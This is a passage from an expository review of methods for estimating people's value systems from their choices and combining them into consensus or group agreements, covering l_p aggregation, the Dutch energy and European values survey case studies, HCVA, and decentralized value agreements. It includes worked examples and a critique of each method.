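A result of 0.5 means the two options serve the value equally well. Comparing the city route with the highway gives 0.57 for efficiency and 0.31 for sustainability. A neural network then learns scores that reproduce these numbers. A weighted sum requires knowing how much better one option is, so knowing only which is better would not be enough. If experts cannot supply such precise comparisons, ratings on a simple scale can approximate them.

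They learn the weights with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the goals that would explain observed behaviour. The program starts with a set of weights and calculates how an agent with those weights would act. It compares how often this hypothetical agent and the observed one take each action in each situation, and adjusts the weights until the frequencies match.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested the method in two simulations. In the first, firefighters weigh professionalism (good practice) against proximity (saving as many lives as possible, even at great risk). The learned weights were within 0.002 of the true ones. The learned value systems ordered more than 99% of random pairs of action sequences correctly.

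In the second simulation, drivers on a network of 714 road segments in Shanghai weigh sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned value systems reproduced the drivers' routes perfectly, but some of the weights were wrong. One driver was indifferent to sustainability, with true weights of 0, 0.33 and 0.67, but the program learned 0.148, 0.405 and 0.447. Faster roads in this network also tend to save fuel, so different weights can lead to the same routes. The error is harmless as long as the roads stay the same, but it could mislead a regulator considering a norm that separates speed from fuel use, such as a ban on the most polluting cars on fast roads.

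These conditions were favourable because the simulated agents acted on weighted sums of the values, and the program had access to their complete decision rules, not just a sample of trips. Real people also make mistakes. A driver on a slow route may want to save fuel or may have misjudged the traffic. Liscio and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Mindermann and Armstrong, who argue that behaviour alone cannot reveal both how rational people are and what they prefer. An assumption about how people decide is also needed.

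The method also assumes that all agents understand the values in the same way, so it estimates individual preferences but not individual interpretations. If a traveller who puts safety first avoids passport checks because she thinks they are useless, the method would estimate that she cares little about safety. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to whole societies by grouping members into clusters, each with its own value system.

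### Reasons after the choice and values missing from the list

Asking people for their reasons makes their behaviour less ambiguous only if they give their real reasons. In the Dutch survey, people divided their points first and explained their choices afterwards. Haidt, the psychologist behind moral foundations theory, argues that moral judgements come mainly from quick intuitions rather than deliberation. If he is right, some participants may have given a respectable justification for a choice they had made on other grounds. Liscio and colleagues acknowledge Haidt's view but set it aside because they aim to support public deliberation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions.

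People may not have a fixed ranking of values to discover. A proposition accompanying Liscio's dissertation, *Context-Specific Value Inference via Hybrid Intelligence*, is that people construct their value preferences when they make a decision. The 2024 paper, however, justifies estimating these preferences partly because they tend to be stable over time and can therefore guide long-term policy. If Liscio's proposition is correct, a municipality should be careful about reusing rankings from an energy survey in a later decision on another topic, such as housing.

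No estimation method can find a value that is missing from its list. Reducing the Dutch list from 18 values to five simplified the analysis, but it made a participant whose reasons mention only the 13 dropped values look the same as one who gave no reasons. The combined method then defaults to the shared matrix and ranks cost-effectiveness as that person's top value.

The most direct remedy is to show people their estimated value systems and let them object. Liscio and colleagues (2023) imagine a citizen called Amber who takes part in an online consultation on COVID-19 rules. Her estimated value system differs noticeably from that of the society, so her software agent checks whether the list of values omits something she cares about and whether it has misread her behaviour. It may also ask her why she supported a particular proposal. The Dutch participants had no chance to object, because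 the evaluators judged the rankings on their behalf.

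## Combining many people's value systems into one

Estimation gives a regulator one value system per person, but the regulator needs a single one to choose norms for everybody. In *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*, Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to compute this consensus value system, and Lera-Leri and colleagues extended the method in 2024. In *Finding Our Moral Values*, Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso (2025) knew of no other published method.

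### One formula, used twice

The method assumes that all the value systems cover the same values and the same options. People can differ in their value interpretations and in their value preferences. Lera-Leri and colleagues combine people's interpretations separately from their preferences, but use the same formula for both.

The formula treats each person's answers as a list of numbers. The list might contain the positions of five values in the person's ranking, or all the cells of a value-option matrix. Let Tᵢ[j] be entry j in person i's list and S[j] the same entry in the consensus. The consensus is the list S that minimises the distance

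U_p = ( Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · |Tᵢ[j] − S[j]|^p )^(1/p)

Here wᵢ is person i's weight, and the aggregation parameter p is at least 1. For each entry, the formula raises the gap between each person's number and the consensus to the power p and multiplies it by the person's weight, then adds up the results across all people and entries. The higher p is, the more a large gap counts compared with a small one. At p = ∞, only the largest gap matters, and the consensus is the one that minimizes that gap.

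The distance comes from research on group decisions. In *The design of socially optimal decisions in a consensus scenario* (2011), González-Pachón and Romero used a version of it to find compromises between following the majority and respecting minority groups. In *Bentham, Marx and Rawls ethical principles* (2016), they derived three ethical principles from the distance. They link p = 1 to Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism and p = ∞ to John Rawls's concern for the worst-off. The principle they name after Marx requires everyone to disagree with the consensus by the same amount. Lera-Leri and colleagues leave it out because often no consensus satisfies it.

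### Five people and one value

Suppose five people with equal weights rank the same value 1st, 1st, 1st, 2nd and 5th. The table compares three possible consensus positions.

| Consensus position | Sum of gaps (p = 1) | Sum of squared gaps (p = 2) | Largest gap (p = ∞) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **5** | 17 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | **12** | 3 |
| 3 | 9 | 17 | **2** |

With p = 1, the consensus is the median, 1. Moving it towards 2 would bring it closer to two people's positions but further from three people's. With p = 2, the consensus is the mean, 2. With p = ∞, it is 3, halfway between the two extremes, regardless of how many people are at each. If a thousand people placed the value first and one placed it fifth, the consensus would still be 3.

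Other values of p give results in between. For p = 3, the consensus is √6, or about 2.45.

### Solving the problem

Lera-Leri and colleagues prove that minimising this distance is a case of ℓp-regression, a standard problem with existing solvers. ℓp-regression finds the x that minimises ‖Ax − b‖_p, where ‖v‖_p is the p-th root of the sum of |v_k|^p. Here x is the consensus, b contains everybody's answers in one long column, and multiplying x by A repeats the consensus once for each person so that it lines up with their answers. In the example, b is (1, 1, 1, 2, 5) and A is a column of five ones. Lera-Leri and colleagues include the weights by multiplying person i's rows in both A and b by wᵢ^(1/p), which becomes wᵢ when the formula raises each gap to the power p.

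The value of p determines how to solve the problem:

- For p = 1 and p = ∞, linear programming works, because a program can replace each absolute value with two linear inequalities.
- For p = 2, the answer is the weighted mean of people's numbers, Σ wᵢTᵢ / Σ wᵢ.
- For any other p, Lera-Leri and colleagues use iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS), which turns the problem into a series of weighted means.

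The basic version of IRLS starts from the ordinary mean. It multiplies each person's weight by their gap from the mean raised to the power p − 2, computes a new weighted mean, and repeats.

This can fail even in the five-person example. With p = 3, each person's weight equals their gap. The gaps from the mean of 2 are 1, 1, 1, 0 and 3, so the next weighted mean is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 15) / 6 = 3. The gaps from 3 are 2, 2, 2, 1 and 2, so the one after that is (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 10) / 9 = 2. The calculation keeps alternating between 2 and 3 and never reaches 2.45.

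Adil, Peng and Sachdeva (2019), in *Fast, Provably convergent IRLS Algorithm for p-norm Linear Regression*, developed the version that Lera-Leri and colleagues use. This version adds a small amount to every weight. It then moves in the direction of each new weighted solution, to the point where the distance is smallest. In the example, it goes from 2 straight to 2.45.

Lera-Leri and colleagues state that this algorithm converges for any p, but Adil and colleagues prove convergence only for finite p of at least 2. *Improved ℓp Regression via Iteratively Reweighted Least Squares* (Ene, Nguyen and Vladu, 2025) presents a faster algorithm that covers every finite p above 1.

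Speed matters little here, however, because when p is finite, each entry of the consensus affects only its own gaps, so a program can compute the entries one at a time. A general solver is more useful when the entries depend on each other, for example because the consensus must be a complete ranking without ties. Salas-Molina, Bistaffa and Rodríguez-Aguilar (2024), in *A General Approach for Computing a Consensus in Group Decision Making*, allow such constraints and solve the problem with second-order cone programming, an extension of linear programming.

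### The Dutch energy survey

Lera-Leri and colleagues first applied the method to 795 value systems estimated from the choices and reasons in the Dutch PVE. They gave everyone the same weight. The table gives each value's position in the consensus ranking, with 1 at the top.

| p | Cost-effectiveness | Nature and landscape | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
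| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.65 | 2.95 | 2.96 | 2.94 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

Two values count as tied if their positions differ by 0.05 or less. At p = 1, cost-effectiveness and nature therefore tie for first place, and the other three values tie behind them. From p = 2 to p = 10, cost-effectiveness comes first, nature comes second, and the other three remain tied behind them.

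At p = ∞, all five values tie at position 3, halfway between first and last, because at least one person ranks each value first and another ranks it last. Compared with p = 1, this consensus reduces the largest gap between a person and the consensus from 3 positions to 2, and raises the average gap by only 8%. But it doesn't help the municipality choose between policies that serve different values.

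The value-option matrix turned out worse. At p = 2, each cell of the consensus is the share of people whose own matrix has a 1 there, meaning that the value is relevant to the option. The highest shares are 45.2% for leadership in the option where the municipality takes the lead, and 39.6% for self-determination in the option where residents do it themselves. No share reaches half, so at p = 1 every cell is 0, as if no value were relevant to any option. At p = ∞ every cell is 0.5, because for each cell at least one person marked 1 and another marked 0, so the matrices at p = 1 and p = ∞ don't distinguish between the options.

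Intermediate values of p also lose information. If a share s of people mark a cell 1, setting the derivative of the distance to zero gives the consensus x for that cell:

x / (1 − x) = (s / (1 − s))^(1/(p − 1))

Only three of the 795 people marked leadership as relevant to becoming a major energy supplier. The consensus for that cell is 0.004 at p = 2, 0.06 at p = 3 and 0.35 at p = 10. At p = 10, the cell that 359 people (45.2%) marked has a consensus of 0.49, so the view of three people counts for almost as much as the view of 359.

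A zero in a person's matrix may mean only that the person did not write about that value, because the shares closely follow how often people mentioned each value in their reasons. The all-zero matrix at p = 1 may therefore partly reflect short answers.

### Religion and permissiveness in 34 countries

The second case study uses the EVS, treats 34 countries as the individuals, and covers two values, religiosity and permissiveness. A country's preference for religiosity is the share of its respondents who say religion is important in their lives, which ranges from 0.22 in Czechia to 0.94 in Georgia. Its preference for permissiveness is the remaining share. Lera-Leri and colleagues computed the consensus once with equal weights and once with weights proportional to population.

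| p | Preference for religiosity, equal weights | Preference for religiosity, population weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.504 | 0.444 |
| 2 | 0.535 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.548 | 0.521 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | 0.580 |

A number above 0.5 puts religiosity first. With equal weights, religiosity always comes first. With population weights, permissiveness comes first at p = 1 and p = 2, because populous countries such as Germany, France and Great Britain favour it, but religiosity comes first at p = 3. Anyone who can choose p after seeing these results can therefore choose which value comes first.

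The weights also affect value interpretation. Each country has scores for how divorce and parenting by same-sex couples affect religiosity and permissiveness. At p = 1 with population weights, both actions promote both values. With equal weights, same-sex parenting demotes both values, with scores of −0.288 for religiosity and −0.054 for permissiveness.

The order is less certain than it looks in the table. At p = 1 with equal weights, the consensus is the median across countries, but 17 countries are at 0.48 or below and the other 17 are at 0.51 or above. Every number from 0.48 to 0.51 gives the same total distance, and the reported 0.504 is just the one the solver returned, so the formula does not determine which value comes first.

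The flip at p = 3 is also hard to defend as a view of Europeans in general. A country's preference is a share of people, so the population-weighted mean at p = 2 estimates that 49.5% of the combined population find religion important. At p = 3 religiosity comes first even though that share is below half, because the higher p gives more weight to countries far from the middle, such as Georgia.

### Gaps that p = ∞ leaves open

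At p = ∞, the formula determines only the entries where people disagree most. In the EVS data, the widest disagreement is about how much same-sex parenting promotes permissiveness, with values from −0.85 in Azerbaijan to 0.70 in Iceland. The best consensus value is halfway between them, at about −0.08, which leaves a gap of 0.775 to each country.

Any other entry can vary as long as none of its gaps exceeds 0.775. For divorce and permissiveness, the scores range from −0.45 in Armenia to 0.76 in Sweden, so every consensus value from about −0.02 to 0.33 is equally good. The 2022 paper reports 0.234 for this entry and the 2024 paper reports 0.159 from the same data, and both are correct solutions. For divorce and religiosity, the data do not determine whether the consensus should be positive or negative.

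One remedy is to take the midpoint between the extremes separately for each entry. The consensus approaches these midpoints as a finite p grows, and the 2024 figures are close to them.

Another remedy is to minimise two distances together. Salas-Molina and colleagues did this with data from seven recreational users of a forest in Lycksele, Sweden, who had compared five criteria for managing it. Simply adding the distances for p = 1 and p = ∞ gave the same result as the consensus for p = 1, because the first distance was 184.17 and the second only 4. The researchers therefore divided each distance by the lowest value it could reach on its own.

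| Distance minimised | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 1.05 | 6.00 |
| p = 2 | 1.20 | 4.57 |
| p = ∞ | 3.03 | 4.00 |
| p = 1 and p = ∞ together | 1.13 | 4.00 |

The combined consensus has the same largest gap as p = ∞ and nearly the same average gap as p = 1. So in this case, most of the larger average gap under p = ∞ came from the solver's arbitrary choice among equally good solutions, and very little from accommodating the most distant views. A regulator who wants to use p = ∞ should at least add a second criterion like this one.

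### Choosing p

To help a decision maker choose p, Lera-Leri and colleagues calculate two values of p, the transition point and the limit point. The transition point is the p whose consensus is equally far from the consensus at p = 1 and the one at p = ∞. In the five-person example it is p = 2, which gives a consensus of 2, halfway between 1 (at p = 1) and 3 (at p = ∞). They call values of p below the transition point utilitarian and values above it egalitarian. The limit point is the p beyond which raising p hardly changes the minimum distance.

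| Data | Transition point | Limit point |
|---|---|---|
| PVE rankings | about 3 | 13 |
| PVE value-option matrices | about 3 | 15 |
| EVS preferences | between 2 and 3 | 6 |
| EVS interpretations | between 2 and 3 | 7 |

The transition point can differ between preferences and interpretations, so the same p can fall on different sides of it. With population weights in the EVS data, p = 2.5 is slightly utilitarian for preferences but egalitarian for interpretations. Lera-Leri and colleagues therefore advise decision makers to plot the distances for both, find the range of p where the two agree, and choose p with that range in mind. Decision makers should also check how much a higher p increases the average gap and how much it reduces the largest one.

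This advice helps a regulator who already knows whether to favour the majority or the most distant views, but it doesn't help with that decision. The limit point can also be misleading, because the ranking can still change after the distance has become nearly constant. In the Dutch survey, cost-effectiveness is still clearly ahead at p = 10 and moves towards 3 only slowly, so it would probably still be ahead at the limit point of 13, but at p = ∞ it ties with everything else.

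Salas-Molina and colleagues find values of p other than 1, 2 and ∞ hard to interpret. In their forest data, every p of 3 or more gave much the same result as p = ∞, but they caution that other data may differ. The Dutch rankings do differ, keeping the same order from p = 2 to p = 10.

Abia Alonso and colleagues link the choice of p to the type of decision. Their example is participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money. They recommend p = 1 if turnout is high and representative, and p = ∞ for decisions that matter greatly to a few people, such as replacing stairs with ramps. If richer residents vote more than poorer ones, they suggest an intermediate p to correct the imbalance.

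The last recommendation is doubtful, because the effect of p depends only on how far people are from the consensus, not on their income. A higher p would give more influence to a rich resident with extreme views but would not help poorer residents with moderate views. The weights wᵢ are a better tool for correcting for uneven turnout, since a regulator can raise them for any group that voted too little. Similarly, p = ∞ helps wheelchair users only if their value systems are far from the consensus, regardless of how much they need the ramps.

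A regulator could also let the members vote on p, or accept several agreements instead of one.

### Whether "utilitarian" and "egalitarian" fit

Lera-Leri and colleagues call p = 1 utilitarian and say it maximises total welfare, but the formula contains no measure of welfare. Minimising the total distance maximises total welfare only if welfare falls with distance at the same rate for every person and every value. In the Dutch survey, one resident may hardly mind if the consensus places nature three positions lower than she does, while another may be upset by a difference of one. The formula counts the first gap as three times as large. It also treats the step from first to second place as equal to the step from fourth to fifth.

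People's welfare depends on the norms or policies the regulator chooses, and only indirectly on the consensus value system. Abia Alonso and colleagues point out that a consensus about values need not lead to decisions people would agree on. They propose measuring the distance between two value systems by how much the resulting decisions would differ. For a participatory budget, that would mean comparing the projects each value system would fund. This distance would be closer to what utilitarians care about, but it still would not measure how much each person gains or loses.

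The egalitarian label has a similar problem. Rawls was concerned with the worst-off members of society, whereas p = ∞ minimises the largest disagreement. Salas-Molina and colleagues illustrate the principle with a town choosing between a car park and a cycle lane. They call the cyclists the worst-off group, but show only that cyclists are a minority. A wealthy person with unusual values can be further from the consensus than a poor person with common values.

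Even if disagreement is what matters, the person with the largest single gap may not disagree most overall. Suppose one person is 2 positions away from the consensus on one value and agrees on the other four, while another is 1.5 positions away on all five. The first has the largest single gap, but the second has a total gap of 7.5, compared with the first person's 2. At p = ∞, the formula used by Lera-Leri and colleagues focuses on the first person. Abia Alonso and colleagues instead calculate each person's overall distance before applying p, so their version would focus on the second person if distance is measured by total gap.

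Another problem is that population weights have no effect at p = ∞, which is why both columns of the EVS table end at 0.580. Georgia and Czechia alone determine this number, whatever their populations. Treating countries equally in this way gives a citizen of a small country more influence than a citizen of a large one.

The weights disappear at p = ∞ because Lera-Leri and colleagues multiply by the weight after raising the gap to the power p. Egalitarianism does not require this. Salas-Molina and colleagues, following González-Pachón and Romero, multiply the gap by the weight first, so the weights still affect the result. Suppose one country is at 0, another is at 1, and the first has three times the weight. At p = ∞, the consensus is 0.5 with the first formula and 0.25 with the second, where the weighted gaps are equal (3 × 0.25 = 1 × 0.75).

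Describing what the calculation does, without implying whether it is fair, would avoid these problems. Bulteau, Shahaf and colleagues, for example, describe a general model of voting in which each voter names an ideal option and prefers options closer to it. The possible rules range from minimising the sum of distances to minimising the maximum distance.

### When people interpret a value in opposite ways

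Averaging can also produce an interpretation that nobody holds. Abia Alonso and colleagues give the example of gun control, which some people think promotes security and others think harms it by preventing people from defending themselves. If half of the society scores gun control at 1 and half at −1, the consensus at p = 2 is 0, meaning that gun control has no effect on security, which both sides would reject. With p = 1, a 51% majority would set the consensus to its own score.

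The method works better when people's interpretations of a value differ only slightly. For opposed interpretations, Abia Alonso and colleagues suggest grouping people with similar views and computing a separate consensus for each group. They also suggest splitting the value, for example into public security and personal security. Supporters and opponents of gun control could then agree on how it affects each one and disagree only about which matters more. Schwartz's list of nineteen values similarly separates societal from personal security. If a regulator discovers the problem only at this stage, however, people's value systems have to be estimated again with the longer list.

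## Choosing the aggregation rule jointly or forming several agreements

A consensus value system may fit only a few of the people it covers, and its contents depend on p, which somebody has to choose. Researchers have responded by letting the members of the society help choose p, or by letting people form groups, each with its own agreement.

### Letting the members choose p

Trevorrow and Ajmeri (2025), in *Hierarchical Consensus Value Aggregation for Value-Aligned Multi-Agent Systems*, start from the observation that people have views about how a group should decide, as well as about values. They imagine a citizen called Bob who wants hospital decisions to be egalitarian and decisions about a metro line to be utilitarian. A designer who sets one p for both ignores what Bob thinks. Their method, HCVA, instead derives p from the agents' own preferences. In each context, it asks every agent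 for:

- value preferences, a number from 0 to 1 for each pair of values, where 0.5 means indifference;
- action judgements, a number from −1 to 1 for how far each action demotes or promotes each value;
- principle preferences, a number from 0 to 1 for each pair of ethical principles, here utilitarianism (p = 1) and egalitarianism (p = ∞).

HCVA aggregates the principle preferences with p = 1, then 1.1, 1.2 and so on, until the result changes by less than 0.005 from one p to the next. It averages these results and picks the p whose result is closest to the average. It then uses this p to aggregate the value preferences and the action judgements.

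The method searches over many values of p because combining opinions about p itself requires a value of p. Averaging avoids singling one out, but the procedure still isn't neutral. Trevorrow and Ajmeri note that a larger stopping threshold would tilt the average towards low values of p.

A more serious problem is that HCVA picks the p with the most typical result, which may not be the p that the agents favour. If every agent preferred egalitarianism with a strength of 0.9, every p would give a result of 0.9. Taken literally, the procedure would then stop almost immediately and choose a p at the utilitarian end, even though the agents are unanimously egalitarian. A rule that turned a stronger preference for egalitarianism into a higher p would avoid this.

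HCVA is also less new than Trevorrow and Ajmeri suggest. Salas-Molina and colleagues had already let each stakeholder choose an ethical principle and weight each principle by the size of the group that supports it. Their method minimises the distances for all the chosen principles together, whereas HCVA selects one p.

### The test on European survey data

Trevorrow and Ajmeri tested HCVA on the 2016 European Social Survey, treating 23 countries as the agents. The two values were traditionalism and hedonism, and the action was an EU-wide social benefit scheme. They based principle preferences on responses to the statement that in a fair society, differences in standards of living should be small, counting agreement as egalitarian and disagreement as utilitarian.

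This is a poor measure of what people think about p. Someone can want small differences in income without wanting the most distant opinions to pull the consensus towards them. A utilitarian may also agree with the statement, believing that money does more good for the poor than for the rich. Trevorrow and Ajmeri acknowledge that the question was not designed for this purpose.

They compared HCVA with four other methods. They assigned each country's vote to the consensus closest to its value system. They also ranked all five consensuses by closeness for each country, giving four points to the closest and none to the furthest (a Borda count).

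| Method | First-choice votes | Borda points | Median distance from the consensus |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 1 | 4 | 27 | 0.318 |
| p = 10, standing in for ∞ | 1 | 18 | 0.651 |
| transition point, p = 2.2 | 7 | 70 | 0.062 |
| several values of p together | 1 | 39 | 0.076 |
| HCVA, p = 2.5 | 10 | 76 | 0.114 |

HCVA won both votes, although its median distance was larger than that of two other methods. Its lead over the transition point comes from very small differences between the two consensuses. To two decimal places, their action judgements are the same and their value preferences differ by only 0.01. When Trevorrow and Ajmeri treated each respondent as an agent, HCVA's consensus was the closest for 23,004 of 39,939 people.

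A further test replaced the real principle preferences with eight simulated sets. With countries as agents, HCVA did best only when the principle preferences strongly matched the agents' own values, and the transition point did best in the other seven cases. In the one case where HCVA did best, all five methods scored exactly as they had with the real data. HCVA probably produced p = 2.5 both times, so its success on the real and simulated data may be the same result.

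The condition under which HCVA won also conflicts with one of the method's assumptions. Trevorrow and Ajmeri assume that people state their principles from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, without considering whether a principle would favour their own values. Otherwise, somebody with unusual values could pose as an egalitarian to gain influence. But in the simulation that HCVA won, the agents preferred whichever principle brought the consensus close to their own values.

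People who choose a principle impartially may get a consensus further from their values. This counts against HCVA in the votes, which ignore people's preferences among principles. The votes therefore don't test whether people accept an unwelcome result more readily when they had a say in how it was reached. That possibility is the main reason for letting people choose the rule, and testing it would require asking them.

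### Groups that settle on their own agreements

*Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement of a single consensus. Each agent has a matrix of scores for how well each option serves each value, and a set of weights for the values. It also has two confidence bounds, which limit how far it will move on the scores and on the weights. Agents link with others whose views are close enough, and each connected group works out its own value system.

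In their example, four friends choose between a private car and car sharing. They score both options from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) on power, tradition and safety. The numbers in the table are in that order.

| Friend | Private car | Car sharing | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| 2 | 6, 3, 3 | 2, 5, 5 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 |
| 3 | 2, 1, 3 | 6, 7, 3 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 |
| 4 | 1, 1, 1 | 7, 7, 7 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 |

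An agent loses utility as the agreed scores move away from its own, and loses it faster on values to which it gives more weight. If xᵢ is agent i's own score, x the agreed score and ωᵢ the weight that the agent gives to the value, the utility from that score is

u = −((x − xᵢ) / (1 − ωᵢ))²

The total utility is the sum over all the scores. Friends 2 and 3 both give the private car a safety score of 3. Moving that score by one point lowers utility by 6.25 units for friend 2, who gives safety a weight of 0.6, but by only 2.04 for friend 3, whose weight is 0.3.

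In each round, every agent updates its matrix of scores Xᵢ by the rule

Xᵢ(t+1) = P[ Xᵢ(t) + ε Σⱼ (Xⱼ(t) − Xᵢ(t)) + α(t) ∇uᵢ(Xᵢ(t)) ]

The sum runs over the agents j to which agent i currently has a link. Agent i moves its scores a fraction ε of the way towards those of each linked agent. The last term pulls them back towards its original scores, because ∇uᵢ is the direction in which its utility rises fastest. The step size α(t) shrinks over time so that the group can settle. P brings any score outside the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one. The weights follow the same rule, with P keeping their sum at 1.

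Suppose friends 3 and 4 have a link and ε is 0.2. Their safety scores for the private car start at 3 and 1, and after one round they are 2.6 and 1.4. From then on, each round also moves each friend's score back toward its original value. Both scores settle at about 1.85, slightly closer to friend 4's starting score because friend 4 gives safety more weight.

After each round, the agents redraw their links. Two agents are linked if the distance between their current scores is below the smaller of their two bounds, and the same is true of their weights. Under standard conditions on the step sizes and links, each connected group converges to the value system that maximises its members' total utility. Since the losses are squared, the agreed scores are weighted means, so each group reaches a p = 2 consensus in which people have more influence on the values they care about most.

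### What the bounds do and do not guarantee

The friends' example has no bounds, but the distances between their matrices show what different bounds would do if everyone had the same bound on scores and the bound on weights were too loose to matter. Friends 3 and 4 are 4.7 apart, friends 2 and 3 are 6.6 apart, and friend 2 is 8.1 from both friend 1 and friend 4. Friend 1 is 11.9 from friend 3 and 14.7 from friend 4.

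| Bound on scores | Groups |
|---|---|
| 4 | each friend alone |
| 5 | friends 3 and 4 together, friends 1 and 2 each alone |
| 7 | friends 2, 3 and 4 together, friend 1 alone |
| 8.2 | all four together |

In the last case, the agreement places car sharing above the private car on all three values, the opposite of friend 1's view. It is also 8.6 away from friend 1's original scores, although friend 1 was willing to move only 8.2. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues define an acceptable agreement as one within every member's bounds, but the rule for links compares current scores, which have already moved. Friend 1 first links to friend 2 alone, and friends 3 and 4 then move both of them further from their original scores. A final check against each agent's original scores would detect the violation.

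### Eight energy agreements and two Europes

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues applied the method to 876 value systems from the Dutch PVE and to the countries in the EVS. They gave all agents the same bounds, taken from the distances between pairs of agents. If the bound is the first quartile of these distances, for example, a quarter of the pairs are closer together than the bound.

| Bound | PVE: groups | PVE: average distance between members' matrices | EVS: groups | EVS: average distance between members' matrices |
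|---|---|---|---|---|
| first quartile | 45 | 0.29 | 11 | 0.10 |
| median | 8 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.52 |
| third quartile | 3 | 1.86 | 1 | 0.84 |
| maximum | 1 | 2.47 | not run | not run |

Nobody asked the Dutch participants how far they would move from their own positions, so the study shows how the grouping works but doesn't measure people's willingness to compromise.

For the Dutch data, Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues prefer the median bound, which gives eight groups. They ranked the six energy options for each group using TOPSIS, a standard method that favours options close to an ideal option and far from the worst possible one. Option o6, becoming a major energy supplier, comes first in one group and last in another. It received the fewest points in the survey overall, so a single consensus would hide its supporters. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the eight groups, so it is unclear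 how many supporters there are.

With the median bound, the European countries split into two groups. The mostly Eastern European group, which includes Italy and Portugal, puts religiosity first, while the mostly Western European group puts permissiveness first. According to the paper, the religious group also views divorce and same-sex parenting more favourably. This seems inconsistent with the country data, since religious respondents in Georgia, the most religious of the countries, mostly reject divorce. The labels on the two groups' matrices are probably swapped.

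In the Dutch data, the tightest bound produced one large group and many much smaller ones, including a lot with only one member. A person alone keeps their own value system and loses no utility, so tight bounds raise average utility partly by aggregating less. With a bound close to zero, people with different views would each be alone and perfectly satisfied, but the municipality would have no agreement among them.

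This matters for the main result, a substantial improvement in individual utilities over the method of Lera-Leri and colleagues. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues measured the improvement with the same utility function that their method maximises. Even with a single group, their agreement can't have a lower total utility than a consensus at any p, and splitting a group can't lower the total because each part could keep the old agreement. The comparison therefore shows only how large the gain is by this measure. They also compared their results only with the utilitarian and egalitarian versions of the older method, not with p = 2, which is the closest to their own.

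They also mention privacy as an advantage, since agents can share data with their neighbours instead of sending it to a central server. In the experiments, however, every agent could compare itself with every other agent in each round, which removes most of that advantage.

### Learning the groups from people's choices

Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues need to know everyone's value system before they can form groups. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) instead finds the groups while estimating the value systems. It represents a society by one shared interpretation of the values, several sets of value weights, and an assignment of each person to one of these sets.

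There is a trade-off between representativeness and conciseness. Representativeness is the average share of a person's choices that their group's weights reproduce. Conciseness is the share of comparisons on which the two most similar groups disagree, so it is low if two groups are nearly duplicates. The algorithm assigns each person to the group whose weights best reproduce their choices, adjusts the weights and the shared interpretation to fit the new groups, and repeats. It also makes occasional random changes to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

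Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tried this on 388 Swiss train travellers, each of whom had chosen between two routes nine times. A single value system reproduced 80.7% of the choices, and three reproduced 84.5%.

| Group | Average size | Main weights | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| comfort | 262 | comfort 0.92 | 86.5% |
| time | 88 | time 0.70, comfort 0.26 | 79.7% |
| cost | 38 | cost 0.89 | 81.6% |

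The gain from three groups is about a third of a choice per traveller. Some of it may be chance, since the algorithm puts each person wherever their nine choices fit best. But the groups do seem to reflect something real, because they differ in trip purpose, which the algorithm had no information about. Business trips made up 23% of the time group and 9% of the whole sample, and shopping trips were twice as common in the cost group as overall.

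The size of the comfort group is less certain. The researchers counted a route as more comfortable if it had both fewer changes and more frequent trains. In the 28% of cases where these criteria did not both favour the same route, the algorithm could rank either route as more comfortable to fit the travellers' decisions. "Comfort" may therefore include other reasons for choosing a route.

In their 2026 paper on societies, Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues extend the method to sequences of actions. The algorithm also learns a policy for each group, a rule for what to do in every situation. During learning, agents see new examples of behaviour and say which they prefer, both overall and on each value. These new comparisons matter because weights that reproduce a fixed set of comparisons may still produce bad behaviour.

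They tested it on two simulated societies. One had 15 firefighters with five value systems. In the other, 28 drivers with 14 value systems weighed reaching their destination against safety and comfort.

| Method | Firefighters: groups | Firefighters: representativeness | Drivers: groups | Drivers: representativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 algorithm | 2 | 91.5% | 1–5 | 77.1% |
| existing method for learning several objectives | 2–4 | 92.2% | 5–9 | 89.0% |
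| 2026 algorithm | 4–5 | 96.8% | 4–6 | 90.8% |

So about five groups were enough to represent 14 value systems fairly well. The 2025 algorithm's policies performed badly in both societies, while the new policies came close to the best available trade-offs between the values.

Some of the groups were nearly redundant. The two most similar groups disagreed on only about 5% of comparisons in either society, and two groups with different weights sometimes ended up with the same policy. The interpretation of comfort matched only 75% of the drivers' own comparisons.

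Both versions assume that people largely agree on what serves each value and differ only in how much weight they give each value. The simulated agents met this assumption by design. If people disagreed about whether gun control promotes security, no set of groups could represent both sides properly, because all the groups share one interpretation. The method of Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suits such a dispute better because it allows interpretations to differ between groups.

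### When one decision has to cover everyone

Forming several agreements is useful when different groups can follow different policies. A journey planner can list fast trains first for one traveller and cheap ones first for another. The four friends can take two cars. Hernández-Sánchez and colleagues suggest that the Dutch municipality could adopt different energy policies in areas where one group has a large majority. This would work only if people with similar values live near each other and the policy can be local. Residents of one village could generate their own energy while the next village leaves it to the market, but the municipality can't become a major energy supplier for only some of its residents.

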